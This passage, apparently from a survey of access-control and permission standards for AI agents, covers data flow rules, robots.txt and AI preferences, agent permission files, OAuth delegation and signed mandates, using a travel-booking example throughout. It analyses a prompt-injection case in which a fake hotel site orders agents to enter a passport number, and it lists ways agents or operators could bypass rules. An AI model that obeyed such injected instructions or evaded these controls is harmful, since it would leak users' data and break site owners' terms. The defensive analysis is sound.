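Audits cannot undo some harms, since punishing a hospital does not make a leaked diagnosis secret again. *Beyond Secrecy* (2007), an essay from the MIT group, accepts that nobody wants their financial or health records all over the web. But it argues that much of the data that can hurt people is already accessible, so they also need limits on how powerful institutions may use it. Weitzner and colleagues add that perfect compliance is the wrong standard, since most people obey most laws even though nothing physically stops them from breaking them.

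This reply is persuasive for information that many people already have, such as Alice's interest in her child's illness, and for cases where blocking access could be dangerous, such as a medical emergency. It is much weaker for a passport number, which only a few companies need and software can withhold from everyone else. Seneviratne presents HTTPA as a supplement to access control, and the trip task needs both. An enforcement point can stop the assistant from sending the number to a sub-agent, but an audit may be the only check on what the airline does with it.

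Deterrence also works only if someone fears the penalty. A fine may persuade the company behind an assistant to test it more carefully, but it will not stop a model that has misunderstood an instruction halfway through a task.

### Tracing a database result to its inputs

Databases can keep more exact provenance than most systems, because the software knows every step of the query that produced a result. Suppose one table contains the trip, in a row labelled t₁, and another contains two payments: p₁, 400 euros for the flight, and p₂, 180 euros for the hotel. A query that matches the payments to the trip and adds them up returns 580. Its provenance is:

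t₁·p₁ + t₁·p₂

The multiplication sign means that the query needed both rows, here the trip and a payment. The plus sign means that both combinations contributed to the total. Substituting different values into this formula, called a provenance polynomial, answers different questions. Replacing t₁ with 1 and each payment label with its amount gives the total of 580. Replacing every label with 1 gives 2, the number of payments behind the total.

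*Data Flow Control*, by Charlie Summers and Eugene Wu of Columbia University, turns this kind of record into rules that a database enforces while it runs a query. The first of two problems they had to solve was that databases rearrange queries to run them faster, which can change the formula from t₁·p₁ + t₁·p₂ to t₁·(p₁ + p₂). The result is the same, but a rule that counts labels would count four in the first formula and three in the second. Summers and Wu therefore apply each rule to the list of products, t₁·p₁ and t₁·p₂, which is the same however the database runs the query.

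The other problem is that recording full provenance can slow a query by anywhere from 20 percent to a factor of 10,000. That is tolerable for an occasional audit but not for every query an AI agent sends.

### Rules for agents that query a database

Summers and Wu's main example is an AI agent that prepares tax returns. It has permission to read credit card receipts, so ordinary access control does not restrict what it makes from them. It might list a purchase that never happened, or deduct the full price of a meal when US law allows half. Their rule language, PGN, can prohibit both. A similar rule for the traveller's passport number could be:

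```
SOURCE PassportNumbers
SINK OutgoingRequests
CONSTRAINT OutgoingRequests.purpose = 'booking'
ON FAIL KILL
```

The rule applies to any query that reads from the source table and writes to the sink table. If a new row violates the constraint, "KILL" cancels the whole query, while "REMOVE" would drop only that row. Another clause lets a rule consult other tables, for instance to check whether the user is an administrator. Somebody still has to fill in the purpose label truthfully, but the database now tracks whether the passport number contributed to the request.

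Summers and Wu's software, Passant, enforces the rules by rewriting each query before the database runs it. One of their rules requires any published result to draw on more than one person's receipts. If the agent queries total spending by city, Passant adds a count of the different people whose receipts make up each total. The database computes the count in the same pass as the total, drops any city with only one person, and removes the extra column, so it never has to store the full formula. This works for rules that need only running figures such as counts, sums and maximums. Passant uses slower methods for some others.

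Summers and Wu tested Passant on a standard set of queries with five database systems. On one of them, DuckDB, it added less than 10 percent to the running time of every query but one. That query checked only whether a matching row existed, and Passant had to replace the check with a slower operation. An older method that records full provenance made some of the queries hundreds of times slower. Across the five systems, the queries Passant rewrote were on average slightly faster than the originals.

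They also compared Passant with a language model, GPT-5.2, by having each check 1,000 proposed changes to a table, 30 percent of which broke the rules. Both made the right decision every time, but Passant was about 100 times faster. In a different test, Summers and Wu found that language models checking queries against as many as 32 rules at once became less reliable as the rules and data grew.

Passant can also handle a million rules written from one template, such as each person's minimum group size for results based on their receipts, by keeping only the strictest rule. The computation needed stays constant, but one person who asks for a group of 10,000 sets the minimum for everybody, even for results that do not include that person's data. Summers and Wu would like to support rules that apply only when a person's own data is involved, but such rules can quickly become too hard to compute.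 A service with many customers would therefore struggle to give each traveller their own terms this way.

Passant checks one query at a time, and Summers and Wu leave longer sequences of an agent's actions to future work. This matters for the passport rule because the assistant could use two queries. The first would read the number into the language model's context, the text the model works from. The second would write an outgoing request, with the number copied from the context. The rule would not apply to the second query because that query never reads the passport table.

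PROV does not solve this either. W3C notes that when an activity uses one thing and generates another, the second may not derive from the first. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. Someone can check the painting for the colour, but a language model's output can depend on anything in its context. A logger can either list the whole mailbox as a source of every message or ask the model for its sources and record an answer that may be wrong.

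As with usage control, the safest course is to keep the passport number away from the model, and PGN offers a way to do this. Its keyword "REQUIRED" rejects any new row that does not draw on a given table. Summers and Wu use it to stop the tax agent from inventing receipts. The same keyword could help ensure that the database copies every passport number in an outgoing request straight from the passport table. The traveller's emails are harder to protect this way, because the model has to read them to find out where the meeting is.

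## Permission files that tell web agents what they may do

Website owners also want to limit what AI agents do on their sites. The owner of a travel site may welcome an agent that buys a ticket, but not one that runs thousands of searches and books nothing. Site owners have published limits for automated visitors since 1994 in a file called robots.txt, and several groups are now trying to extend the idea to AI agents.

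### Why search engines obeyed robots.txt

Martijn Koster introduced robots.txt for crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk, and the IETF standardised it in 2022. A crawler should fetch the file from a fixed address before it fetches anything else on the site. A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), gives this example for two of OpenAI's crawlers:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
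Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

In robots.txt, "User-agent" introduces the name of a crawler. This site blocks GPTBot, which collects pages for training AI models, from every page, but lets OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search feature, fetch everything. As Vaughan points out, the format covers only which pages a crawler may fetch, not what its operator does with them afterwards. The site can allow search but not training only because OpenAI uses a different crawler for each, and it needs another entry for every other company's crawler.

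Nothing forces a crawler to follow a site's rules. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the major search engines have consistently done so anyway, and that voluntary rules can work when both sides' incentives are aligned enough. Search engines sent visitors to the sites they crawled, so most sites wanted to be crawled, and the engines lost little by skipping the few pages that were closed to them.

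AI companies' crawlers send sites far fewer visitors per page fetched than Google's does. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that handles over 16 percent of internet traffic. Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers such as Google's.

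Those figures show what site owners want, not whether AI crawlers comply. Marro and colleagues report that scrapers, which try to gather as much data as possible, often ignore robots.txt, but give no rates. A site owner can check the server log for forbidden pages fetched under a declared name such as GPTBot. A crawler that uses a false name is harder to catch. Bandara and colleagues cite a case involving the AI search company Perplexity as evidence that some operators change their crawlers' identifiers to get around restrictions. A compliance rate based on declared names would therefore miss some crawlers that deliberately evade the rules.

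### The IETF's AI Preferences

Around the start of 2025, the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to let sites state how others may use their content after fetching it. The members disagreed more than expected. According to slides from an IETF meeting in November 2025, the group's final call for agreement had failed, and its chairs had moved the target date from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms, according to the minutes of another IETF meeting. It still had not finished that November.

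Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the group's draft from August, define two kinds of use. A site that accepts search engines but not AI training would write:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

Training means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Search means directing people to the original page, and does not include writing summaries of it. If two statements about the same content conflict, the stricter one applies. If a site does not mention a use, its preference is "unknown", and the draft lets each company decide what to do. The labels are case-sensitive, so a site that wrote "Train-AI=n" would also leave its preference on training unknown.

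The main dispute is over uses that are neither training nor search, such as an AI system reading a page to answer someone's question. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group had mostly settled its definitions of training and search by early November but was still arguing about this wider category. This category matters most for the trip task, because the assistant would read a hotel's page to advise the traveller.

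On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal that covers only training. Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that sites write an ordinary robots.txt entry with a purpose in place of the crawler's name. Many existing crawlers could read this without new software, and a site could refuse training by every participating company at once. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper notes that its lack of standing may not matter if the four largest search and AI providers all support it by 2027, as they have promised.

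The entry may mean different things at different companies, however. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to apply it to "foundational generative AI training". According to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026), Google will also apply it to grounding, which means using web pages to support its Gemini models' answers. A site owner who uses the entry only to stay out of Gemini's training data could therefore be left out of its answers too.

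Breaches of a training preference are also harder to detect than breaches of an ordinary robots.txt rule. A company could fetch a page for search, as the site allows, and later train a model on it, and the site's log would look the same as if it hadn't. Companies do face some outside pressure to comply. Cooper writes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but it gives regulators a reason to ask what a company did with the pages it collected.

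### How agent-permissions.json works

AI Preferences covers the use of content, but AI agents also fill in forms, send messages and buy things. In January 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a separate file, agent-permissions.json, for such actions. They argue that sites with no way to state conditions often block all automated visitors, including useful assistants and accessibility tools.

*agent-permissions.json* is a specification from the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group (LAS-WG), to which Marro and colleagues belong. An agent looks for the file at a fixed address, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, though a page can link to a different file that overrides it. A typical file would consist mostly of rules about parts of a page. Each rule has a verb, a selector and a value that allows or forbids the action. There are 15 verbs, such as "read_content", "click_element" and "submit_form",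 and a wildcard for all of them. The selector uses CSS, the notation web designers use to pick out parts of a page, so "#pay" is the element named "pay" and "*" is everything.

A rule can also have modifiers that limit how often, how many times at once, or at what hours an agent may do something, or that require a person to confirm the action.

For behaviour that does not correspond to any one button, such as sending unsolicited messages, the file has guidelines in ordinary language, each marked "MUST", "MUST NOT", "SHOULD" or "SHOULD NOT". It can also list the site's APIs, interfaces for exchanging structured requests with other programs. Marro and colleagues want agents to use these where possible because they are more reliable than clicking through pages designed for people.

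A setting called "strict" determines whether an agent may do things that no rule mentions. ODRL has no such setting.

### A travel site's file

Marro and colleagues give the example of a booking assistant that may check seat availability but may not pay without human approval. A travel site could express this as follows:

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2027-02-01T12:00:00Z"
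  },
  "strict": false,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#flight-search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": {
        "max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#pay",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#checkout",
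      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "execute_script",
      "selector": "*",
      "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Hold seats on several flights for one trip." }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "mcp",
      "endpoint": "https://travel.example/mcp",
      "description": "Search for flights and book them" }
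  ]
}
```

Since "strict" is false, the assistant may read pages and fill in the passenger's details without a rule that specifically allows it. It may run 30 flight searches an hour. Payment needs three rules because the assistant could pay by clicking the button, by submitting the checkout form directly, or by running a script that does either. A rule for the button alone would leave the other two routes open.

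The API entry opens a fourth route by pointing to a service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools. The rules about buttons and forms do not apply there, so the site would have to require approval in the API as well.

The file overlaps with only one of the traveller's rules, asking before paying. Its modifiers can count actions but not euros, so it cannot express the 600-euro limit. LAS-WG excludes dealings between agents, so the file cannot cover the rule about the sub-agent either. The assistant would have to follow both the traveller's rules and the site's, which the specification allows because an agent may always be stricter than the file requires.

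### What the browser layer can block

An agent that uses ordinary web pages usually controls a browser through a driver, a program that turns the model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The driver is a natural place to enforce a permission file because it can check each action against the file before the action reaches the page. LAS-WG's *Agent Permissions Python Library* provides this check. It takes a verb and a page element and returns whether the action is allowed and whether a person must confirm it. The developer still has to build the confirmation step.

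The library turns the guidelines into text for the model's prompt. The model may misread that text or lose track of it during a long task, and no other component then blocks an action that violates the guidelines.

| Part of the travel site's file | What applies it |
|---|---|
| No scripts | The driver blocks them |
| 30 searches an hour | The driver counts them |
| Approval before payment | The driver holds the click or form until someone answers |
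| No holding seats on several flights | The model's reading of the guideline |
| Use the API where possible | The agent's planning; this is only advice |

The driver protects the site from a model's mistakes, but it runs on the agent operator's machine, so the operator can remove the check. The rate limit applies separately to each running copy of an agent, so a thousand copies could run 30,000 searches an hour without breaking the rule.

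Ordinary website maintenance can also stop rules from working. If a designer changes the payment button's ID, the rule for "#pay" no longer matches anything, and the driver will allow the click. Marro and colleagues built a second tool that crawls a site and turns plain instructions, such as a ban on registering accounts, into rules with the right selectors. The site's owner could run it again after each redesign to update the rules.

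New versions of the format could cause a similar problem. Marro and colleagues expect later versions to add fields that older agents can ignore, but LAS-WG's current schema rejects any file that contains an unknown field. The agent should then treat the file as absent and use its own default policy. If a site adopted a new feature early, agents that had not been updated could ignore all its rules, including the old ones.

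The two tools show that the format can work in software. Marro and colleagues do not report how many sites or agents use it, how often agents comply, or how accurately their generator picks the right elements. LAS-WG describes the standard as a work in progress.

### The case for leaving enforcement out

Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the format. They argue that small sites could not afford to run it, and that tying the format to one method of detecting and slowing down unwanted visitors would soon make it outdated, because those methods will keep changing. A site can add whatever enforcement it likes and use the file as the standard for judging visitors. It would then only have to check whether an automated visitor was following the published rules, instead of guessing whether it was malicious.

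This is a sensible division of work, and robots.txt spread partly because a site needed only a text file. But a site can check whether visitors follow only some of its rules. It can count searches and see which forms a visitor submits, but not whether the traveller approved the payment, because that happens between the traveller and the assistant.

The site also has to identify which visitors are agents, because people may click on things that agents may not. An agent that ignores the file can look like a person. Marro and colleagues hope that sites will block only the agents that break the rules, and that developers will comply to avoid being blocked. Both hopes depend on distinguishing between compliant agents, other agents and people, and the file provides no way to do that.

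Even then, only some sites would want to take part. Marro and colleagues expect the format to suit shops, booking services and public records, which benefit when an agent completes a task. A site that relies on advertising loses money when an agent visits in a person's place, even if the agent follows the site's rules.

### Instructions from a hostile site

The guidelines put the agent at risk because a hostile site can write them. A fake hotel site could include a guideline that agents "MUST" enter the guest's passport number before viewing prices. Using text to try to take control of a model in this way is called prompt injection. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted, keep its rules separate from the user's instructions, and limit which parts of it can affect critical actions.

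They also argue that the file is not a fundamentally new way to attack an agent, since any web page can contain hostile text. That is true, but a developer who supports the format has told the model to take the file's text seriously, so the model may be more likely to follow a hostile instruction there than in a hotel review.

One precaution would be to let guidelines restrict an agent but never make it disclose or spend anything. The fake hotel's demand would then have no effect. A site could still add "MUST NOT compare our prices with other sites", which is not deceptive but works against the traveller. The specification leaves the agent's developer to decide which restrictions a site is entitled to impose.

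Vaughan's rule against relying on a model's reading of prose would avoid the problem, but it would require dropping the guidelines and any rule that a site cannot tie to a button or a form.

### Declared intent in agents.txt

In June 2026, Bandara and colleagues proposed a file called agents.txt that does depend on identification. Every request from an agent would include headers that name the agent system, describe whom it represents and declare its intent. The agent would choose the intent from a short list: personal use, search, training, commercial use or research. The site's file sets terms for each type of visitor, as in this shortened version of their example:

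```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: conditional
license-required: true

[malicious-bot]
allow: false
```

Tokens here are the short pieces of text that language models process. Another section lets agents use their owners' paid subscriptions with a credential from the subscriber.

The terms in agents.txt depend on agents declaring their intent honestly. Bandara and colleagues write that it "is not an honor system", because a server can read the declared intent and apply the matching terms automatically, but the agent chooses what to declare. A company collecting training data would need a licence if it declared "training" and would get 100,000 free tokens a day if it declared "personal-use". By posing as a thousand personal agents, it could collect 100 million tokens a day. The last section of the example is even weaker, because no intent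 on the list corresponds to "malicious-bot" and a malicious bot would be unlikely to declare itself as one.

The proposal also includes a digital signature, which a site could check against a public registry of agent operators. This would make it harder to impersonate a well-known assistant, but Bandara and colleagues concede that an operator with its own valid key can still lie about its intent. They compare this to email, where similar signatures reduced some kinds of abuse without ending spam.

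A declaration can also be true when the agent makes it and become false later. For example, an assistant may fetch a hotel page for a traveller, and its vendor may later train a model on the conversation that includes the page. Like the purpose labels in EPAL and ODRL, the intent header describes a future use that the server cannot observe.

Signed identities would still be useful. A site that caught an operator lying would know whom to block or complain about, and it could limit the operator's total traffic without trusting any claim about its intent. Setting limits for each user is harder because the headers allow an agent to represent an anonymous person, so a site would struggle to distinguish ten thousand travellers using the same assistant from one crawler pretending to be that many people.

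Bandara and colleagues suggest watching for agents whose behaviour does not fit their declared intent, such as a "personal" agent that reads an entire archive. They note that no system can yet do this across the web, and that it raises privacy concerns. To recognise abnormal reading, a site would have to monitor what ordinary people's assistants read.

### How the incentive to lie differs from P3P

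A P3P policy described the conduct of the site that published it, so any incentive to lie was the site's. The newer files set rules for the web agents that visit a site, which changes who benefits from a breach and who could notice it.

| Format | Whose conduct it covers | Who gains from a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | The site that wrote it | The site | Hardly anyone outside the site |
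| robots.txt | Crawlers | The crawler's operator | The site, if the crawler uses its real name |
| AI Preferences | Companies that use the content | Those companies | Hardly anyone outside them |
| agent-permissions.json | Visiting agents | The agent's operator or user | The site, for some page rules |
| agents.txt | Visiting agents | The agent's operator or user | The site, for volume but not intent |

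A travel site has little reason to publish permissions it does not mean, because it loses bookings if it forbids something it would welcome, and gets more of what it dislikes if it allows it. The operator of an agent that reads the file has more reason to lie. With agent-permissions.json, an operator could advertise that its agent complies while leaving the checks switched off. With agents.txt, the agent would have to make a false statement in each request, which at least leaves a record on the site's server.

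The user may also want the agent to break a site's rules. Someone trying to buy scarce concert tickets might prefer an assistant that ignores the site's rate limit, and Marro and colleagues accept that some people will tell their own agents to disregard the rules. They expect large commercial providers to follow the rules to protect their reputations and to avoid legal trouble or being blocked. That is plausible for a well-known company, but an agent that skips confirmations and limits will also finish some tasks that a compliant one cannot, and customers may notice.

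Neither agent-permissions.json nor agents.txt has a field for what the site does with the passport number that the assistant types into its form. P3P was meant to give the traveller that kind of information.

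## Credentials that carry a person's permission to an agent

Permission files such as agent-permissions.json set out a website's terms. A person's own permission reaches a service in a credential, which their agent presents with each request. A service that holds people's mail or money already has to check credentials to keep strangers out, so a limit written into a credential is more likely to work than a limit in a file that visitors can ignore.

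### How OAuth works

The usual system for such credentials is OAuth. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that it is nearly two decades old, and that people who let an application see their calendar without giving it their password have probably used it. The traveller could connect the assistant to a mailbox in four steps:

1. The assistant sends the traveller to the mail service's own page with a list of the scopes it wants. In OAuth, a scope is a short label that the service has defined, such as "mail.read".
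2. The traveller signs in on that page, so the assistant never sees the password, and approves the list.
3. The mail service issues the assistant an access token, which is valid for those scopes.
4. The assistant sends the token with every request, and the service refuses any request that the token does not cover.

Many of these are bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash because anyone who steals one can use it. If a hostile web page tricked the assistant into revealing its token, the page's owner could read the traveller's mail. An OAuth extension ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. This does not help if hostile text takes control of the assistant, because the assistant has the key.

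### What a "read mail" scope leaves out

The assistant may need only three messages to find out where the meeting is, but "mail.read" would cover the whole mailbox, including medical results, old passport scans and password-reset links from other services. A mail service could define a scope for one folder or one sender, but the traveller might not know which messages the assistant will need.

Some limits fit in a scope. *DAAP* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, would let a scope end with a constraint, such as a maximum of 500 on payments. Limits on purpose and deletion fit badly because the mail service checks the token only when a request arrives. The service can see which message the assistant wants, but not why the assistant wants it or what it does with the message afterwards. A token that expired after 24 hours would stop the assistant from reading the passport number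 again, but would not delete any copy in its notes.

### Naming the agent and the payment

With an ordinary token, an airline may see only the traveller's account, as though the traveller had clicked the buttons. The IETF standardised a remedy called token exchange in 2020. The assistant presents the traveller's token together with one of its own and receives a new token that names both:

```json
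{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "act": { "sub": "trip-assistant" }
}
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority the token carries, "aud" the service the token is for, and "act" (for actor) the agent making the request. The airline can therefore record which bookings the assistant made and block the assistant without locking out the traveller. If the assistant passed the job to a sub-agent, the token could list both. The airline should still base its decision only on the traveller and the agent currently acting, because under the standard, earlier actors are only background information.

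An agent does not always need the person's authority. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an office agent that acts on the employee's behalf in one query and uses its own identity for a company database. The agent cannot send email; a separate program sends it after someone approves.

Another OAuth extension, which the IETF standardised in 2023, replaces the short scope label with structured authorization details. The service defines a type of request and the fields that go with it. A payment company could define one like this:

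```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "travel_payment",
  "recipient": "Example Airline",
  "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "400.00" }
}]
```

The traveller would see the recipient and the amount on the payment company's page before approving the payment, which is close to the rule about asking before paying. The 600-euro total is harder to enforce, because if the assistant pays for the hotel through a different company, neither company sees both payments.

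The standard also requires services to reject any type or field they do not recognise. Internet Explorer ignored unknown tokens in P3P's compact policies, so it did not reject "AMZN".

PDPP, a draft specification from April 2026, uses the structured format to grant apps and AI agents access to personal data. A service could easily add a field for a deletion deadline, but it could not check whether the agent met it.

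### Three tokens for one delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller credential. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth in which an identity provider vouches for the person who signs in. The traveller would register the assistant with that provider, and the assistant would then carry three tokens:

| Token | What it establishes | What else it can contain |
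|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Who the traveller is | The same information as an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | Which agent is acting | Its abilities, limitations and documentation |
| Delegation token | That the traveller authorised this agent | Scope, expiry date, a way to revoke it, a summary of the goal |

The traveller signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two. An airline that trusts the identity provider can check all three before it gives the assistant access.

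South and colleagues also want the tokens to list an agent's limitations for the services it uses. They describe a doctor's diagnostic agent that can read only text. A medical portal gives the agent a patient's full file, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent makes a diagnosis without the video. The doctor overlooks the caveat at the end. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

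Telling a service more can hurt the traveller. An airline that could read the goal and the spending limit would learn that this customer must be in a certain city on Tuesday and can pay up to 600 euros. It would be better for the traveller if a bank or payment company checked the limit, since neither sets the fare.

South and colleagues suggest that users state the limits in plain language and a language model translate them into formal rules. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model turns this into an access policy that lists the project's directories and denies access to "financials2023". The user then corrects or approves the policy, and ordinary software enforces it.

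South and colleagues argue that the policy should mainly limit which resources an agent can reach, because software can enforce such limits even after someone has tricked the model. Limits on tasks are harder to write formally, so users could add those in plain language. This is a proposed design, and they leave the reliability of translating instructions into policies to future work. Later tests of ODRL translation give some reason for concern, since models often wrote well-formed policies that misstated the instruction.

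The user's review is meant to catch such errors, but some are easy to miss. The policy in the example names one year's financial folder, so if someone creates "financials2024" inside the project's directories, the agent might be able to read it, although the user's original sentence clearly excluded it. South and colleagues also warn that people who face too many approval requests start granting them without looking.

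### Drafts on agent identity

Standards for identifying agents are still at an early stage. *AIP* (2026), an individual draft at the IETF, argues that OAuth's token subject field cannot identify an autonomous agent. It adds a credential for the agent and a record of the delegation chain back to a named person. Prompt injection is outside its scope, but the person could revoke a compromised agent's credentials immediately.

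Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is drafting a separate protocol called AAuth, in which agents sign every request. An early version of *AAuth* (2026) presents it as a complement to OAuth, which remains the right choice where an application can register in advance and needs only fixed scopes. Those conditions fit a calendar app better than an assistant that finds a new hotel site partway through a task. By August, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) had reached its tenth revision but still listed no working group.

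In September 2026, the IETF's OAuth group discussed a new way to tie tokens to keys. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October 2026, without waiting for the IETF, Meta and Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, announced the Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy). A company publishes a file at /.well-known/poppy.json that describes how visiting agents sign in and what they can do. The sign-in uses OAuth.

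Before the protocol, companies tried to detect agents visiting their sites, and agents tried to avoid detection. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes the choice as all or nothing. Either a company blocks agents, or an agent signs in as the customer and can do everything the customer can. Meta had its own reason to want an end to this conflict. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that a month earlier Meta had launched Muse, an agent that opens its own browser and shops on other companies' sites.

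The protocol's website illustrates the levels in between with a hotel:

| Level | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Blocked | No agents |
| Search for rooms | Any agent |
| See reservations | An agent whose user has signed in |
| Book a room | An agent whose user approves |
| Full access | An agent that acts as the user |

The first draft was much coarser than this. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, customers could choose only between read-only and write access. Version 1.0, which Sierra announced on 13 November, lets each company define its own scopes, with a description for the customer and hints about the risk. An airline's file could include:

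```json
"scopes": {
  "trips:read": "See your flights and seats",
  "trips:write": "Book, change or cancel flights"
},
"scope_hints": {
  "trips:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
  "trips:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
}
```

The assistant could use the second hint to warn the traveller before asking for write access. But the airline decides which permissions to offer, and here it combines booking with cancelling, so the traveller cannot allow one without the other. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) adds that most customers will accept whatever defaults a company recommends, which effectively makes the defaults the standard.

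The protocol can also tie approval to a particular action. Charles (2026), who built software for the first draft, explains in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* that the company proposes an action in numbered revisions and the person approves one exact revision. Approval of a 400-euro fare would therefore not cover the same flight at 450 euros. However, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on the roadmap when version 1.0 came out. Until signed approvals are added, an airline has no signature from the traveller to show that the assistant asked for approval.

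### Who joined and what works

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as launch participants alongside Meta and Sierra. The list omits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor sits on OpenAI's board. By mid-November there were over 100 partners, and PyTorchKR describes a sheet of their logos that includes OpenAI and Visa.

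A company's logo is weak evidence of commitment, because companies join several of these projects at once. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Stripe and Shopify already supported a Visa protocol that the article calls a rival. Meta also appears with Google and Amazon in Handa's September 2026 slides on a shared shopping protocol. Visa's protocol overlaps only partly with Poppy. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains that Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity, whereas Poppy covers what the customer has allowed the agent to do. A closer competitor is PACT, which Decagon launched on the same day as Poppy.

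Adoption is further along than for most formats in this field. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page says that version 1.0 is enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant. PyTorchKR reports that Muse first looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits. An assistant can search Turkish Airlines' fares and look up a booking from its reference number and the passenger's surname, but cannot yet complete a purchase within the conversation. Both details usually appear in the confirmation email, so an assistant with a "mail.read" scope could often find the booking too.

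*Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) reports that the protocol went through four drafts in a month. This speed caused compatibility problems. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury and found that all four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent built only for 1.0 could not use those files.

### Signed mandates and chained records

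Poppy leaves the company to define the permissions, whereas *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) starts with the person. A mandate is a signed document in which a principal authorises a particular agent to use particular tools for a limited time. Racioppi modelled it on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law so that lawyers and auditors would recognise it.

Each grant in a mandate names a tool, limits on the details of a call, an optional quota, and whether a conforming call runs automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. The trip task would fit fairly well:

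| Traveller's rule | In a mandate |
|---|---|
| Read mail and calendar to plan the trip | Automatic use of the reading tools, with "trip planning" as the declared purpose |
| Spend at most 600 euros | A quota on total payments |
| Use the passport number for the booking only | A passport field in the booking tool and no other |
| Delete the number within 24 hours | No equivalent, because a grant permits an act but cannot require one |
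| Give a sub-agent the dates and nothing else | A messaging tool that accepts only date fields |
| Ask before paying | Confirmation required for the payment tool |

A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call using ordinary code, without a language model. It refuses any payment that would exceed the quota. It holds every other payment and shows it to the traveller, along with the clause that requires confirmation. Anything no grant covers is forbidden.

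Under Racioppi's formula, the order of the rules means that the proxy permits a call if any automatic grant covers it, even if another grant forbids the same call. In XACML's terms, this is permit-overrides. If a traveller allowed the assistant to submit web forms in general and then forbade one site in a separate grant, the prohibition would have no effect. The exception would have to be in the general grant itself.

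An agent can issue a narrower mandate to a sub-agent, but it cannot add tools, extend the time limit or make a call automatic if it needs confirmation. Narrowing each mandate does not always limit total spending. If the assistant gave two sub-agents 400 euros each, each mandate would be narrower than the original, but together they would exceed the original budget. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation among six open design questions.

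The proxy also logs each decision. Every record includes a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash:

hash₃ = H(hash₂, record₃)

If someone edits record 2, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all the records after it. The operator could recompute the whole chain to hide the edit, so an outside service periodically timestamps the latest state of the log. A dishonest operator could still remove a record before the next timestamp. The log can store a hash in place of a sensitive value such as a passport number. The hash would need random data mixed in, because passport numbers are short enough to guess by trying them all.

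Racioppi has published a plan for testing the system but no results. The targets include adding no more than 5 percent to a tool's typical running time for 95 percent of automatic calls, and logging every call even when parts of the proxy crash. Racioppi also plans to measure how often people abandon confirmation requests and how many real permissions the rule language can express. The last test may be the most informative, because Racioppi deliberately kept the language simple enough to explain each decision with one line per condition.

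The design works best inside one organisation, because the tools must accept connections only from the proxy. Otherwise the agent could bypass it. A company can set this up for its own servers, but an airline will not restrict its website to one traveller's proxy. Racioppi acknowledges that the model does not yet cover an agent with mandates from several organisations.

### What a signature proves

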